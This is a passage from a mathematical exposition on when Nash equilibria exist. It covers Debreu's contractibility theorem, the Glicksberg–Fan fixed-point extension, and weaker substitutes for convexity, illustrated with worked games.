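3. u_i is continuous on that graph;
4. the highest payoff available to player i varies continuously with s_{-i};
5. for every s_{-i}, the set of best responses within A_i(s_{-i}) is contractible.

A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously within itself to one of its points. Every nonempty convex set is contractible, because each point can move in a straight line to one chosen point. An L-shaped set is contractible but not convex. A ring isn't contractible, and this matters because a continuous map from a ring to itself, such as a quarter turn, can move every point. A polyhedron, in Debreu's sense, is any set that one can bend or stretch into a finite union of flat-sided convex pieces, such as a disc, which can be stretched into a square.

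An example of condition 5 is a player who chooses two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and receives −xy. The best responses are the points where x or y is zero. They form an L, which is contractible because it can be shrunk continuously to its corner. The payoff isn't quasi-concave, because (1,0) and (0,1) both give 0 but their midpoint gives −1/4. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to these best responses, but Debreu's theorem can. If a player chooses a single number, the extra generality disappears, because the contractible sets on a line are exactly the intervals.

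Debreu's proof has the same structure as the proof from Kakutani's theorem, but it uses a fixed-point theorem that Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery published in 1946 and Edward Begle extended in 1950. The set of all profiles is again a contractible polyhedron, the product of the players' best-response sets is contractible, and conditions 2 to 4 give a closed graph. Debreu wrote of Kakutani's theorem that the "convexity assumptions were, however, irrelevant". *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory* (Park, 2011) describes later versions that replace contractible sets with acyclic ones, a larger class.

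Condition 4 is awkward to check because it involves both the payoff and the options. Debreu therefore showed that it follows from the other conditions if S_i is compact and A_i is continuous in the following sense: whenever rivals' strategies s_{-i}^m converge to s_{-i} and t_i is an option at s_{-i}, there are options t_i^m at s_{-i}^m that converge to t_i. Dasgupta and Maskin regard the use of this continuity condition as the novel part of Debreu's argument.

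Without it, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each choose a number in [0,1]. Player 2 does best by copying player 1, and player 1 wants as large a number as possible. Player 1 may choose anything in [0,1] when player 2's choice, s_2, is at most one half, but only 0 when s_2 is larger. The graph of player 1's options is closed, and both payoffs are continuous and concave in the player's own choice. But player 1's best response drops from 1 to 0 as s_2 passes one half, so this game has no equilibrium, just like the one in the first section. Player 1 can choose 1 when s_2 equals one half, but cannot choose any number near 1 when s_2 is slightly larger.

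The ordinary existence theorem follows from Debreu's because a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space is a contractible polyhedron, a constant set of options satisfies the continuity condition, and quasi-concave payoffs make each set of best responses convex. Debreu considered only finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces, so his paper doesn't cover strategies that take infinitely many numbers to describe.

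### Fixed points in general spaces

Many models need such strategies. A firm's plan may specify an output for each of infinitely many periods, and a bidder's strategy in an auction may specify a bid for every value the object might have. A mixed strategy on [0,6] is another example, because no finite list of numbers describes every probability distribution on an interval.

Glicksberg (1952, *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*) and Fan independently extended Kakutani's theorem to locally convex Hausdorff spaces. In these spaces, adding points and multiplying them by numbers are continuous operations. "Hausdorff" means that any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. "Locally convex" means that every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods, such as balls in Euclidean space. The conditions on the set K and the correspondence F are otherwise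 the same as in Kakutani's theorem.

Glicksberg's proof reduces the problem to finite dimensions:

1. Choose a small, closed, convex neighbourhood V of the origin that is symmetric, so that it contains −v whenever it contains v. Say that two points are V-close if their difference lies in V.
2. Since K is compact, it contains finitely many points x_1, …, x_k such that every point of K is V-close to at least one of them. Let K_V be the set of all weighted averages of these points, which is finite-dimensional.
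3. For each x in K_V, replace F(x) with the set of points in K_V that are V-close to some point of F(x). This set is nonempty by the choice of x_1, …, x_k, and it is convex because F(x), V and K_V are.
4. Kakutani's theorem now gives a point x_V that is V-close to some point of F(x_V).
5. Let V shrink. Since K is compact, the points x_V accumulate at some x in K, and since F has a closed graph, x belongs to F(x).

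Compactness comes in twice, in choosing finitely many points and in finding the limit.

According to Park, Fan proved the same extension and used it to generalise John von Neumann's 1937 intersection lemma, which can show that a two-player game has an equilibrium. Let U be the set of strategy profiles in which player 2 best responds to player 1, and let V be the set in which player 1 best responds to player 2. If both sets are closed, and each strategy of one player has a nonempty convex set of best responses by the other, the lemma implies that U and V share a profile, which is an equilibrium. In the duopoly, U and V are the lines q_2 = (12 − q_1)/2 and q_1 = (12 − q_2)/2, which cross at (4,4).

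### Glicksberg's theorem on mixed strategies

Glicksberg used his fixed-point theorem to extend Nash's result from finite games to infinite ones. He showed that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if it has finitely many players, each S_i is a nonempty compact Hausdorff space, and each u_i is continuous in the whole profile. The theorem doesn't require convex strategy sets or quasi-concave payoffs. A finite set is compact, and every function on it is continuous, so Nash's theorem is a special case.

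Each probability distribution for player i is a single point in a larger space, the set P_i of all probability distributions on S_i. P_i is convex because a weighted average of two distributions is a distribution. Whether it is compact depends on what it means for distributions to converge. Glicksberg used the weak* topology, in which distributions converge to μ if the expected value of every continuous function converges to its expected value under μ. For example, choosing 1/m for certain converges to choosing 0 for certain as m grows.

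P_i is compact in this topology because S_i is compact. If S_i were the half-line [0,∞), P_i would not be compact. When a player chooses the number m with certainty and m grows without bound, the probability of every bounded interval eventually falls to zero, so no probability distribution can be the limit.

For two players, with distributions f and g, player 1's expected payoff is

E(f, g) = ∬ u_1(x, y) df(x) dg(y).

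The expected payoff is linear in f when g is fixed, because averaging two distributions averages their expected payoffs. It is also jointly continuous in f and g. If u_1(x, y) is a product a(x)b(y) of continuous functions, the expected payoff is the expected value of a times that of b, and both are continuous. Sums of such products approximate every continuous payoff as closely as we like, so the expected payoff is continuous for every continuous u_1.

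Since linear payoffs are quasi-concave, the rest of the proof is the same as for the pure-strategy theorem, except that it uses Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem instead of Kakutani's. In effect, Glicksberg applied the pure-strategy theorem to a new game in which each player's strategy is a probability distribution over their original strategies.

The following game has no pure equilibrium. Two players each choose a number in [0,1], player 1 receives (s_1 − s_2)², and player 2 loses the same amount. Player 2 wants to match player 1, but once the numbers match, player 1 can gain at least 1/4 by moving to an end of the interval. Player 1's payoff falls and then rises in s_1, so it isn't quasi-concave. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium. In this equilibrium, player 2 always chooses 1/2, and player 1 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Against 1/2, player 1's payoff is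 highest at 0 and 1, where it equals 1/4. Against player 1's mixture, player 2's expected loss is s_2²/2 + (1 − s_2)²/2, which is lowest at 1/2, where it is also 1/4.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, place Glicksberg's theorem after a 1938 result by Jean Ville for two-player zero-sum games on [0,1], and stress that Glicksberg's theorem needs both compactness and continuity. A game that Abraham Wald described in 1945 shows that an equilibrium may not exist without compactness. Two players each name a whole number, and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whatever distribution a player uses, the other can name a number large enough to beat it with probability close to 1. The payoffs add up to 0, so at every profile at least one player gets 0 or less and can gain nearly 1 by switching to such a number.

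Khan and colleagues restored existence by broadening what counts as a mixed strategy. An ordinary probability distribution is countably additive, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes add up to the probability of their union. Khan and colleagues required this only for finitely many outcomes at a time, so a strategy can give each whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability 1. They proved that, with such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, even if it has infinitely many players. This covers Wald's game, but not the game in which players receive whatever number they name, because its payoffs are unbounded. The result is also of limited use for modelling a firm's output, since such a strategy may give zero probability to every amount the firm could produce.

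### How three names came to share one theorem

Writers attribute these results differently. Dasgupta and Maskin credit the pure-strategy theorem to Debreu alone and state it with convex strategy sets and quasi-concave payoffs. The main theorem in Debreu's 1952 paper uses contractible sets instead. He defined quasi-concavity only in a historical note describing von Neumann's 1928 theorem. That theorem already gave a pure equilibrium for two-player zero-sum games in which both strategy sets are simplices and each player's payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in the player's own choice.

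The general statement that textbooks use appears in a 1966 paper by Fan. Park (2010), in *A variant of the Nash equilibrium theorem in generalized convex spaces*, quotes it in full and treats it as a formulation of Nash's theorem. Fan's statement has the same conditions as the existence theorem, except that the strategy sets may lie in any Hausdorff topological vector space, even one that is not locally convex.

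The 1966 proof uses an intersection theorem for sets with convex sections, which Fan had published in 1964. One way to apply it is to let E_i be the set of profiles in which player i gets strictly more than the highest payoff available against the rivals' strategies, minus some small ε. For fixed rivals' strategies, the strategies of player i that give a profile in E_i form a nonempty convex set, by quasi-concavity. For a fixed strategy of player i, the rivals' strategies that give a profile in E_i form an open set, by continuity. The theorem then gives a profile that belongs to every E_i, so no player can gain as much as ε by switching. By compactness, these profiles have a limit point as ε shrinks to zero, and that limit point is an exact equilibrium. Quasi-concavity is enough because this argument doesn't involve adding up the players' payoffs, as the proof from total gains does.

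Glicksberg's name is also attached to two other results. *A generalization of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* uses "Glicksberg's theorem" for the result on mixed strategies, and Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 1. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem*, names the fixed-point theorem after Kakutani, Glicksberg and Fan. The pure-strategy theorem probably carries three names because Debreu's theorem implies it directly, and the fixed-point theorem of Glicksberg and Fan implies it when applied to best responses.

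For games in Euclidean spaces, Kakutani's 1941 theorem is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists, so crediting Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan jointly is generous. Someone who needs a precise reference can cite Debreu for pure equilibria in Euclidean spaces, Glicksberg for mixed equilibria, and Fan's 1966 paper for pure equilibria in general spaces.

### When closed and bounded sets are not compact

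In a general space, capping the size of players' strategies may not make the strategy sets compact. The standard example is the space of square-summable sequences, which are infinite lists x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, …) of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The length |x| is the square root of that sum. The unit ball K, the set of all x with |x| ≤ 1, is closed, bounded and convex, but not compact.

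K isn't compact, however. Let e_k be the list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. Each e_k lies in K, but any two are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges. The same argument works in a ball of any size, so no compact set in this space contains a ball.

Existence can fail as a result. Consider the map

T(x) = (√(1 − |x|²), x_1, x_2, x_3, …),

which shifts every number one place to the right and puts a new number in front. T is continuous, and |T(x)|² = (1 − |x|²) + |x|² = 1, so T maps K into itself. Suppose that x = T(x). Then |x| = 1, so the number T puts in front is 0, and x_1 = 0. The shift gives x_2 = x_1 = 0, x_3 = x_2 = 0 and so on, so every number in x is 0. This contradicts |x| = 1, so T has no fixed point.

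The imitation game built from T therefore has no equilibrium. Its payoffs are −|x − y|² for player 1 and −|y − T(x)|² for player 2. Both are continuous and strictly concave in the player's own choice, so compactness is the only condition of the theorem that fails.

The game does have profiles that are almost equilibria. Let x have 99 entries equal to 0.1 and zeros after that. Then |x|² = 0.99, so T puts √0.01 = 0.1 in front, and T(x) has 100 entries equal to 0.1. If player 2 chooses y = T(x), player 2 can't gain by switching, and player 1 can gain only 0.01. With 9,999 entries equal to 0.01, player 1 can gain only 0.0001. As the possible gain shrinks, the lists have more nonzero entries, each of them smaller, and the lists don't converge to any point of K.

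These lists do have a limit under a weaker notion of convergence. In K, weak convergence means that each entry converges separately. Every sequence in K has a weakly convergent subsequence. To find one, we choose a subsequence along which the first entry converges, then a subsequence of that along which the second converges, and so on, and take the nth term of the nth subsequence for each n. The limit lies in K because the squares of its entries can't add up to more than 1. K is therefore weakly compact, as is every closed, bounded and convex set in this space. Without convexity, this can fail. The set of lists of length exactly 1 is closed and bounded but not weakly compact, because e_1, e_2, e_3, … converge weakly to 0, which is outside the set.

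*ABB Theorems* (2025), a paper on maximal points of convex sets, also replaces ordinary compactness with weak compactness, because ordinary compactness is so restrictive in infinite dimensions.

Weak compactness alone doesn't give the game an equilibrium. The near-equilibria converge weakly to the profile (0, 0), where player 2 can gain 1 by switching to T(0) = e_1. The payoffs are continuous in the ordinary sense but not weakly continuous. For instance, when y = 0, player 1's payoff is −1 at every e_k but 0 at their weak limit. The best responses also don't have a closed graph in the weak topology, since player 2's best response to e_k is e_{k+1}, which converges weakly to 0, while the best response to 0 is e_1.

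An equilibrium exists if payoffs are weakly continuous in the whole strategy profile and quasi-concave in each player's own strategy. The fixed-point theorem of Glicksberg and Fan applies because the space with its weak topology is locally convex and Hausdorff.

Discounting can supply the missing continuity. Suppose that x_k is what a player does in period k, and replace the squared distance in both payoffs with a discounted version,

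d(x, y) = Σ_k (x_k − y_k)²/2^k.

On K, d is weakly continuous, because entries far along the list hardly count. Player 2's target also has to be weakly continuous, so we replace T with

R(x) = (√(1 − d(x, 0)), x_1/√2, x_2/2, x_3/√8, …),

where the shift now divides x_k by √(2^k). The squares of the shifted entries add up to d(x, 0), so |R(x)| = 1 and R maps K into itself. The game with payoffs −d(x, y) and −d(y, R(x)) meets all the conditions, and in its equilibrium both players choose the fixed point of R, which begins 0.780, 0.552, 0.276, 0.098.

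## What work do convexity and concavity do?

If strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, every player has a best response to whatever the rivals do, and best responses have a closed graph. But the game may still have no pure-strategy equilibrium if a strategy set has a hole or a gap, or if a payoff has two separate peaks.

### A strategy set with a hole

Kosowsky (2023), in *Nash Equilibrium Existence without Convexity*, gives an example in which player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both on the unit circle centered at the origin. Player 1 receives −|x − y|, so player 1 does best by matching y. Player 2 receives −|x + y|, so player 2 does best by choosing −x. In an equilibrium, x = y and y = −x, so x = −x. Only the origin satisfies this, and it isn't on the circle, so the game has no pure equilibrium. The same is true if player 2 instead does best at x rotated by any smaller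 nonzero angle, because such a rotation moves every point of the circle.

The circle is compact and both payoffs are continuous, but the circle isn't convex, since the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre, which isn't on the circle. If the players can choose any point in the disc, the strategy sets are convex and each payoff is concave in the player's own choice. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose the centre.

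Glicksberg's theorem on mixed strategies doesn't require convex sets, so the game on the circle does have a mixed equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, both players choose a point uniformly at random, which makes every point equally good for each of them.

Some games on a circle have a pure equilibrium. Kosowsky's example has none because each player's best response travels once around the circle whenever the rival's point does. Kosowsky proved that a pure equilibrium exists if best responses are continuous functions that can be deformed continuously into constant functions. The strategy sets must be compact, connected and reasonably regular, which allows circles, spheres and other smooth closed surfaces.

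For example, let two players choose angles a and b on the circle. Player 1 wants a to be close to 90° × sin b, and player 2 wants b to be close to 90° × cos a. Both targets stay in the half of the circle between −90° and 90°, so we can shrink both to a constant by lowering the factor of 90° to zero. The only equilibrium is at about a = 61° and b = 43°. In effect, both players stay on a half-circle, which we could straighten into an interval.

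A strategy set can also fail to be convex because it has gaps, as in Matching Pennies. *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium Points and the Lefschetz Fixed Point Theorem* (Tesfatsion, 1975) proves an existence theorem that allows such sets, provided that a quantity calculated from the best responses isn't zero. In a finite game where every best response is unique, this quantity equals the number of pure equilibria, which is 0 in Matching Pennies. The theorem is therefore of little help for finite games.

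### A payoff with two peaks

Now let both strategy sets be the interval [0,1], which is convex. Player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses y, and the payoffs are

u_1(x, y) = −(x − y)² and u_2(x, y) = (x − y)².

This is the game from the previous section that has no pure equilibrium, with the players' roles swapped. Player 1 copies player 2, and player 2 moves to whichever end of the interval is farther from x.

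The game fails the theorem's conditions only because player 2's payoff falls and then rises as y increases. Player 2's only best responses to x = 1/2 are 0 and 1. If every number between them were also a best response, (1/2, 1/2) would be an equilibrium.

We can derive the mixed equilibrium, and show that there is no other, by looking at how each player responds to randomisation. Suppose player 2 randomises with mean m and variance v. Player 1's expected payoff is then

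−(x − m)² − v,

so player 1's only best response is x = m, without randomising. Player 2 uses only 0 and 1, because u_2 is strictly convex in y. If player 2 chooses 1 with probability q, then m = q, so player 1 chooses x = q. When q is below 1/2, player 2 strictly prefers 1 to 0 and would choose it for certain, which contradicts q < 1/2. When q is above 1/2, player 2 would choose 0 for certain, which is also a contradiction. So q = 1/2. Player 1 chooses 1/2, player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and this is the only equilibrium.

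This game belongs to a class of zero-sum games called convex games. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Game on the unit square*, convex games have optimal strategies that use finitely many points. On [0,1], the player with the concave payoff needs only one point, and the other player needs at most two.

Randomisation helps player 2 here because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) studies games without this linearity. Each action yields several kinds of payoff, such as money and time, and a player applies a utility function to their averages. If the utility functions are strictly quasi-convex, meaning that players prefer extremes to averages, a player who mixes actions with different expected payoffs does worse than by playing the best single action. Some of these games have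 no equilibrium even in mixed strategies.

### Concavity, quasi-concavity and uncertainty

*Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) describes quasi-concavity as a model of diminishing marginal returns, the economic law that each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. That law corresponds to concavity rather than quasi-concavity. For example, the payoff x² on [0,6] is quasi-concave, but its returns increase. Going from 1 to 2 adds 3, and going from 5 to 6 adds 11.

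Quasi-concavity depends only on how a player ranks strategies. Cubing a payoff preserves the ranking, and therefore quasi-concavity, but it can destroy concavity, as it does when x becomes x³ on [0,6]. Only the ranking matters when players know what their rivals will do, which is why quasi-concavity is enough for the pure-strategy theorem. When players are uncertain about their rivals' strategies, they average payoffs, so the sizes of the payoffs matter too.

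Suppose a street vendor chooses a position x on a road from 0 to 4. A crowd gathers at a, and the vendor earns 1 − |x − a| within distance 1 of the crowd and nothing elsewhere. For each a, this payoff has a single peak and is quasi-concave. If the crowd is equally likely to be at 1 or 3, the vendor's expected payoffs are:

| Position | Crowd at 1 | Crowd at 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
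| x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The average has two peaks, so it isn't quasi-concave, and the best positions are 1 and 3 but nothing in between.

Averaging can break quasi-concavity even without the flat stretches of this payoff. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* notes that a strictly quasi-concave payoff gives a unique best response that varies continuously. The payoff 1/(1 + 4(x − a)²) is strictly quasi-concave in x, but its average over a = 1 and a = 3 is about 0.53 at x = 1 and x = 3, and only 0.2 at x = 2.

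With the concave payoff 1 − (x − a)², the same uncertainty gives an average of −(x − 2)², which has one peak, at 2. An average of concave payoffs is always concave, because averaging the inequalities that define concavity for two functions gives the same inequality for their average. Quasi-concavity guarantees only that a payoff between two points is at least the smaller of the payoffs at those points. For the vendor, that minimum is 0 for each crowd, because each crowd is out of reach from one of the two positions. The average payoff, which is 1/2 at both positions, can therefore fall below 1/2 between them.

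This can destroy a pure equilibrium. Suppose a second player chooses a number y in [0,1] that scales the vendor's earnings, by 1 − y if the crowd is at 1 and by y if it is at 3. The second player wants y to be as close as possible to 1 − x/4. If both players know where the crowd is, an equilibrium is x = 1 and y = 3/4 for a crowd at 1, or x = 3 and y = 1/4 for a crowd at 3. If they know only that both places are equally likely, the vendor goes to 1 when y is below 1/2 and to 3 when y is above it. But if the vendor is at 1, the second player chooses y = 3/4, and the vendor then prefers 3. If the vendor is at 3, the second player chooses y = 1/4, and the vendor then prefers 1. The second player chooses y = 1/2 only if x = 2, where the vendor earns nothing and would rather move, so no pure equilibrium exists.

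A model with random demand or private information should therefore have either payoffs that are concave in each possible case or expected payoffs that are quasi-concave.

### Deriving pure equilibria from mixed ones

Because averaging preserves concavity, the pure-strategy theorem for concave payoffs follows from Glicksberg's theorem on mixed strategies. Take a game in which each S_i is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space, and each u_i is continuous and is concave in s_i. For a small ε > 0, change the payoffs to

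u_i^ε(s) = u_i(s) − ε|s_i|².

The changed game has a mixed equilibrium by Glicksberg's theorem. Given the rivals' mixed strategies, player i's expected payoff from a pure strategy s_i is the average of u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) over the rivals' play, minus ε|s_i|². The average is concave in s_i, and the penalty makes the whole expression strictly concave, so it has only one maximizer. A best response puts all its probability on maximizers, so player i plays that strategy with certainty. The same is true of every player, and the equilibrium is therefore a pure strategy profile, s^ε.

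Since no player gains by switching from s^ε, every alternative t_i satisfies

u_i(s^ε) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_{-i}^ε) + ε|s_i^ε|² − ε|t_i|².

Now let ε go to zero. By compactness, some sequence of the profiles s^ε converges to a profile s*. The two penalty terms vanish because S_i is bounded, and continuity gives

u_i(s*) ≥ u_i(t_i, s*_{-i}).

So s* is a pure equilibrium of the original game.

Without the penalty, replacing each player's strategy in a mixed equilibrium with its average doesn't always give a pure equilibrium. Suppose two players choose numbers in [0,1], player 1 always receives 0, and player 2 receives −(s_2 − s_1²)². In one mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 chooses 1/2, the average of s_1². Replacing player 1's strategy with its average gives (1/2, 1/2), but player 2's best response to 1/2 is 1/4. With the penalty, player 1 strictly prefers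 0, so player 2 also chooses 0, and (0,0) is an equilibrium of the original game too.

The derivation still depends on a fixed-point theorem, because Glicksberg's theorem does. The derivation can instead start from Nash's theorem for finite games. We restrict the players to finer and finer grids of strategies, take a mixed equilibrium on each grid, and pass to a limit of these equilibria, which is a mixed equilibrium of the full game.

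For quasi-concave payoffs, the argument fails because a player can have more than one best response to the rivals' mixed strategies. Suppose two players choose x and y in [0,4]. Player 1 earns what the vendor would with a crowd at y, and player 2 earns what the vendor would with a crowd at 4 − x. Both payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave, and (2,2) is a pure equilibrium. But the game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses 1 or 3 with equal probability.

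The penalty shifts the probabilities in this mixed equilibrium but doesn't remove it. With ε = 0.01, player 1 chooses 1 with probability 0.54 and player 2 chooses 1 with probability 0.46. Player 1 then expects 0.46 − 0.01 = 0.45 from choosing 1 and 0.54 − 0.09 = 0.45 from choosing 3, and player 2 also expects 0.45 from either choice. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees that the changed game has a mixed equilibrium, but it may be this one, which doesn't become pure as ε goes to zero. The penalty can even destroy quasi-concavity. If y = 3, player 1's payoff with the penalty is 0 at x = 0, −0.04 at x = 2 and 0.91 at x = 3, so it falls and then rises.

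The theorem for quasi-concave payoffs is still true, because Kakutani's theorem needs only the best responses to pure strategies.

### Best responses without gaps or holes

Several theorems replace convexity with a weaker condition on the shape of best-response sets. Blagojević and Schütte (2025), in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, require these sets to be acyclic, which roughly means that each is in one piece and has no holes of any dimension. An L and a cross are acyclic, but a circle and a pair of points are not. For an ordinary game, they prove that a pure equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous, the set of all profiles is compact, acyclic and reasonably regular, and the set of best responses to every profile is acyclic. Their result extends Tesfatsion's work to generalized games.

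Tesfatsion points out that this condition is strictly weaker than the contractibility Debreu required. For example, the set of all lines through a fixed point in three-dimensional space is acyclic when one counts holes with rational coefficients, but it isn't contractible.

Blagojević and Schütte illustrate the theorem with a game in which two players choose points x and y in a square. Player 1's payoff is

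u_1(x, y) = −min{|x_1 − y_1|, |x_2 − y_2|},

and player 2's payoff is quasi-concave. (Their version also has a joint constraint, which we can leave out.) Player 1 does best by matching y in at least one coordinate, so the best responses form a cross centred at y. The cross isn't convex. If y = (1/2, 1/2), both (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0) give player 1 a payoff of 0, but their midpoint gives −1/4. The cross is contractible, however, because it can shrink along its arms to y.

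Kakutani's theorem can also handle this example. Copying y exactly is always a best response for player 1, so we can ignore the rest of the cross and apply the theorem to that choice together with player 2's convex sets of best responses. Acyclicity matters more when no such choice is available. Suppose player 1 chooses x in the unit square, player 2 chooses a number y in [0,1], and

u_1(x, y) = (y − 1/2)(x_1 − x_2) − x_1x_2 and u_2(x, y) = −(y − 1 + x_1)².

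Player 1's best response is (0,1) when y is below 1/2 and (1,0) when y is above it. At y = 1/2, the best responses form an L that runs from (0,1) through (0,0) to (1,0). Any part of this correspondence with a closed graph must contain both ends of the L at y = 1/2. If it were also convex, it would contain their midpoint, which isn't a best response. Kakutani's theorem therefore can't be applied to the correspondence or to any part of it, but an equilibrium exists at x = (1/2, 0) and y = 1/2 because the L is acyclic.

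This generality requires knowing the shape of every set of best responses, whereas quasi-concavity is a property of the payoff formula that one can often check without finding any best responses. Blagojević and Schütte also stress that compactness remains critical.

### Best responses that rise together

A different approach uses the order of strategies instead of their geometry. Suppose each player chooses a number and that the gain from choosing a higher number never falls when rivals raise theirs. In symbols, if t_i > s_i, then

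u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) − u_i(s_i, s_{-i})

never decreases as any rival's strategy rises. Economists call this property increasing differences, and they call the players' strategies strategic complements. Nessah and Tian (2008), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, list Topkis (1979), Vives (1990) and Milgrom and Roberts (1990) among those who used monotonicity of this kind in place of quasi-concavity.

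Under this condition, each player's largest best response never falls when rivals raise their strategies. If b is a best response to the old strategies, moving up to b from any lower number didn't hurt the player before, so it doesn't hurt now, and at least one best response to the new strategies is b or higher. An equilibrium then exists by Alfred Tarski's theorem that an increasing map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, such as [0,6] or {0, 1, …, 6}.

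With continuous payoffs, we can also reach an equilibrium step by step. We start with every player at their highest strategy and repeatedly move everyone to their largest best response. The first move can't raise any strategy, so the second can't either, and so on. The strategies never rise, so they converge, and since best responses have a closed graph, the limit is an equilibrium.

No payoff in this argument has to be quasi-concave. Suppose two players choose x and y in [0,1], with

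u_1(x, y) = x² − (3/2 − y)x and u_2(x, y) = y² − (3/2 − x)y.

Each payoff is convex in the player's own number, so each player chooses 0 or 1. A player gets 0 from choosing 0 and the rival's number minus 1/2 from choosing 1, so both (0,0) and (1,1) are equilibria. If we change player 2's payoff to y² − (1/2 + x)y, player 2 prefers 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above it. Player 1 still wants to match player 2's choice, but player 2 now wants to choose the opposite of player 1, so no pure equilibrium exists.

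In a Cournot duopoly, each firm produces less when the other produces more, so their outputs are not strategic complements. With only two firms, we can restore complementarity by describing firm 2's choice as its idle capacity, 6 − q_2. Firm 1 then produces more when firm 2 leaves more capacity idle, and vice versa. An equilibrium therefore exists even if firms can make only whole units. Starting from outputs of 6 and 0, the step-by-step method gives (6,3) and then (5,3), where it stops. At (5,3), firm 1 earns 20 and firm 2 earns 12, and neither firm's profit would change if it alone switched to making 4 units. The whole-unit game also has equilibria at (4,4) and (3,5), while the game with divisible output has only (4,4).

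This trick fails with three firms, because we would have to reverse the order of each firm's choices relative to both of the others. Novshek (1985) still proved that Cournot games with falling best responses have equilibria. *Games with Discontinuous Payoffs* (McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky, 2009) gives a simpler proof for two firms.

Monotonicity is a condition on how players affect each other, and it fails whenever one player wants to copy another who wants to avoid being copied. If strategies consist of several numbers, each player's own numbers must also reinforce one another, or at least not conflict. Sato and Kawasaki, who study pure equilibria in finite games, regard monotone best responses as one of the most important assumptions behind existence results.

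*Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) also uses the absence of cycles in best-response graphs. One way to draw such a graph is to add an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player gains by switching to a best response. If no path of arrows returns to its start, every path must end at an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the arrows form a cycle through all four profiles.

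### Best responses on one side

*Existence of Nash Equilibrium in n Person Games without Quasi-Concavity* (Nishimura and Friedman, 1981) assumes compact, convex strategy sets and continuous payoffs but allows best-response sets of any shape. McLennan and colleagues restate the paper's condition as requiring that, at every profile s that isn't an equilibrium, some player i has a coordinate in which all of i's best responses are higher than s_i, or all are lower. If strategies are single numbers, this means that at least one player can reach a best response only by moving in one particular direction.

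McLennan and colleagues also give a version that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It requires a hyperplane (a line, in two dimensions) with s_i strictly on one side and all of i's best responses strictly on the other. Quasi-concave payoffs satisfy this version because a hyperplane can strictly separate a compact convex set from any point outside it.

Urai, in *Fixed Point Theorems and the Existence of Economic Equilibria*, gives a short proof for conditions of this kind. Suppose that no equilibrium exists:

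1. At each profile, some player has a direction in which all of that player's best responses lie. Because best responses have a closed graph, the same direction works at all nearby profiles.
2. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set S of all profiles. Blending their directions continuously gives a direction p(s) at each profile s, with p(s)·(t − s) > 0 for every profile t of best responses to s.
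3. Let F(s) be the set of profiles in S that lie farthest in the direction p(s). This set is nonempty and convex, and F has a closed graph, so by Kakutani's theorem some s* belongs to F(s*).
4. Nothing in S lies farther than s* in the direction p(s*), so p(s*)·(t − s*) ≤ 0 for every t in S. This contradicts step 2.

Kakutani's theorem applies here to the set of points farthest in a given direction. This set is always convex, so it doesn't matter whether the best-response sets are convex.

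For example, let player 1 have the convex payoff x² − (3/2 − y)x on [0,1], and let player 2 want y to be as close as possible to 0.9 − 0.2x. When y = 1/2, player 1's best responses are 0 and 1, so player 1 has no definite direction to move from any x between them. The condition still holds because player 2's target is always at least 0.7, so player 2 would move up from 1/2. The equilibrium is x = 1 and y = 0.7. In the game where player 1 copies and player 2 avoids, the condition fails at (1/2, 1/2) because player 1 is already at a best response and player 2's best responses lie on both sides of 1/2.

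The drawback is that one has to check every profile that isn't an equilibrium, which can take as much work as finding an equilibrium directly. Ziad (2003), in *Nash Equilibria in Pure Strategies*, gives a simpler test for games where strategies are numbers in closed intervals and payoffs are continuous. A pure equilibrium exists if, for each player, the lowest strategy that is a local maximum of the player's payoff is also a global maximum, with the others' strategies held fixed. A payoff may therefore rise to 1, fall to 0 and rise to 1 again, because the proof needs only the first peak. The vendor's payoff with a crowd at 1 or 3 fails the test when y is above 1/2, because the second peak is then higher than the first.

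Some conditions are so weak that every game with a pure equilibrium meets them. Nessah and Tian discuss one of these, diagonal transfer quasi-concavity, which Baye, Tian and Zhou introduced in 1993. It requires that for any finite list of profiles y^1, …, y^m, there is a matching list x^1, …, x^m such that, at any weighted average of some of the x's, at least one of the corresponding y's passes a test. The test is that the gains each player would get by switching alone to their part of that y add up to zero or less. If a game has an equilibrium x*, we can let every x^k be x*, because the only weighted average is then x*, where no player gains by switching alone. This choice requires an equilibrium to begin with, so the condition helps prove existence only when one can find the x's another way.

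## When can an unbounded strategy set be cut down to a bounded one?

Truncation restricts each player to a bounded part of their strategy set, which gives a smaller game that the existence theorem covers. An equilibrium of the smaller game may not be an equilibrium of the original, because a player might gain by switching to a strategy that was cut. If no player can ever gain by leaving the bounded part, any equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original.

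### The truncation lemma

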